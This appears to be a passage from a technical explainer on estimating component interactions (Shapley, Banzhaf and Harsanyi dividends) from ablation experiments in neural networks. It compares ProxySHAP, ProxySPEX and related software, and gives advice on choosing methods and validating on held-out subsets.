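Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but skips the Fourier coefficients. Consider an end point of a tree that predicts c when all components in R are intact and all those in L are ablated. Its contribution to the polynomial f is

c × ∏_{i∈R} x_i × ∏_{i∈L} (1 − x_i)

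Multiplying this out gives its dividends, which are c for the group R, −c for R plus one member of L, c for R plus two members, and so on. Thies and colleagues use this to calculate Shapley and Banzhaf interactions in time proportional to the size of the tree. The time for extracting Fourier coefficients can grow as 4^depth, which makes deep trees impractical.

ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' errors by estimating interactions in the difference between the measured and predicted scores. This correction is noisy. With n players and interactions up to order k, its variance can grow in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1). For trios among 144 heads, n^(k−1) is 20,736. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower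 errors than ProxySPEX when there were few runs, and lower errors than the previous best method when there were many.

Experimenters don't have to program these methods themselves, because shapiq, a Python package for Shapley interactions, includes SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP. Another package, spectralexplain, comes from the SPEX developers and returns Harsanyi dividends as well as Fourier coefficients and several interaction indices. Both packages were designed mainly for the inputs of a model, but they accept any function that turns a list of subsets into scores, including one supplied by an ablation experiment.

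With its default settings, the ProxySPEX code in shapiq keeps the coefficients that account for about 95% of the sum of squares and re-estimates them by regression. It then calculates dividends internally but returns n-Shapley values up to order 2. Users can also change how often the program samples subsets of each size. This is useful for studying a nearly intact network, since the default subsets have about half of the components ablated.

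### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the number of components, the noise in the scores and the number of runs the experimenter can afford.

| Situation | Suitable method | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 15 components | Test all subsets and use the fast transform | 2^n, or 32,768 for 15 |
| A few suspected groups in a network of any size | Measure each dividend directly | 2^k per group of k |
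| All pairs among 100 to 150 components | Measure every dividend up to order 2 | 5,051 to 11,326 |
| Dozens or hundreds of components, noisy scores | ProxySPEX or ProxySHAP | A few times n × log₂ n |
| Few dividends, exact scores, no cancellation | Adaptive pooled tests | On the order of sd log(n/d) |
| Only a short list of important components needed | Fit a model without interactions | Often a few hundred |

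The run counts in the table don't include the number of prompts per run. If the scores are noisy, using some of the compute for more prompts may help more than testing more subsets, particularly for groups of more than two components. The last row is the approach of Bair and colleagues, who searched for the heads behind particular skills and didn't need interactions.

With any method, the recovered dividends should predict the scores of subsets not used in the fit. This matters most when the method considers many possible interactions. Adding all pairs to a model of 144 heads increases the number of terms from 144 to 10,440. Erramilli points out that a true pair and a false one can look the same in the data used for fitting. In one experiment with 128 subsets, Erramilli used 72 to fit the models, 24 to choose between them and 32 for the final test.

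Held-out subsets also help decide when to stop adding terms. Erramilli suggests starting with a model without interactions and adding them only if the error on held-out subsets exceeds the noise and the larger model reliably reduces that error. Interactions met both conditions for the name task in GPT-2 small. For a measure of refusals by Qwen-2.5-7B, a model without interactions already explained 98.3% of the variation, and adding pairwise interactions did not detectably improve it.

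The held-out subsets should resemble the ablations the experimenter wants to predict. A model can do well on networks with half their heads missing and still be wrong about networks with only two heads missing. Good predictions also don't guarantee that each dividend is right, because errors in several dividends can cancel. The experimenter can check the few groups that matter most by running all 2^k subsets of each group of k components and calculating its dividend directly.
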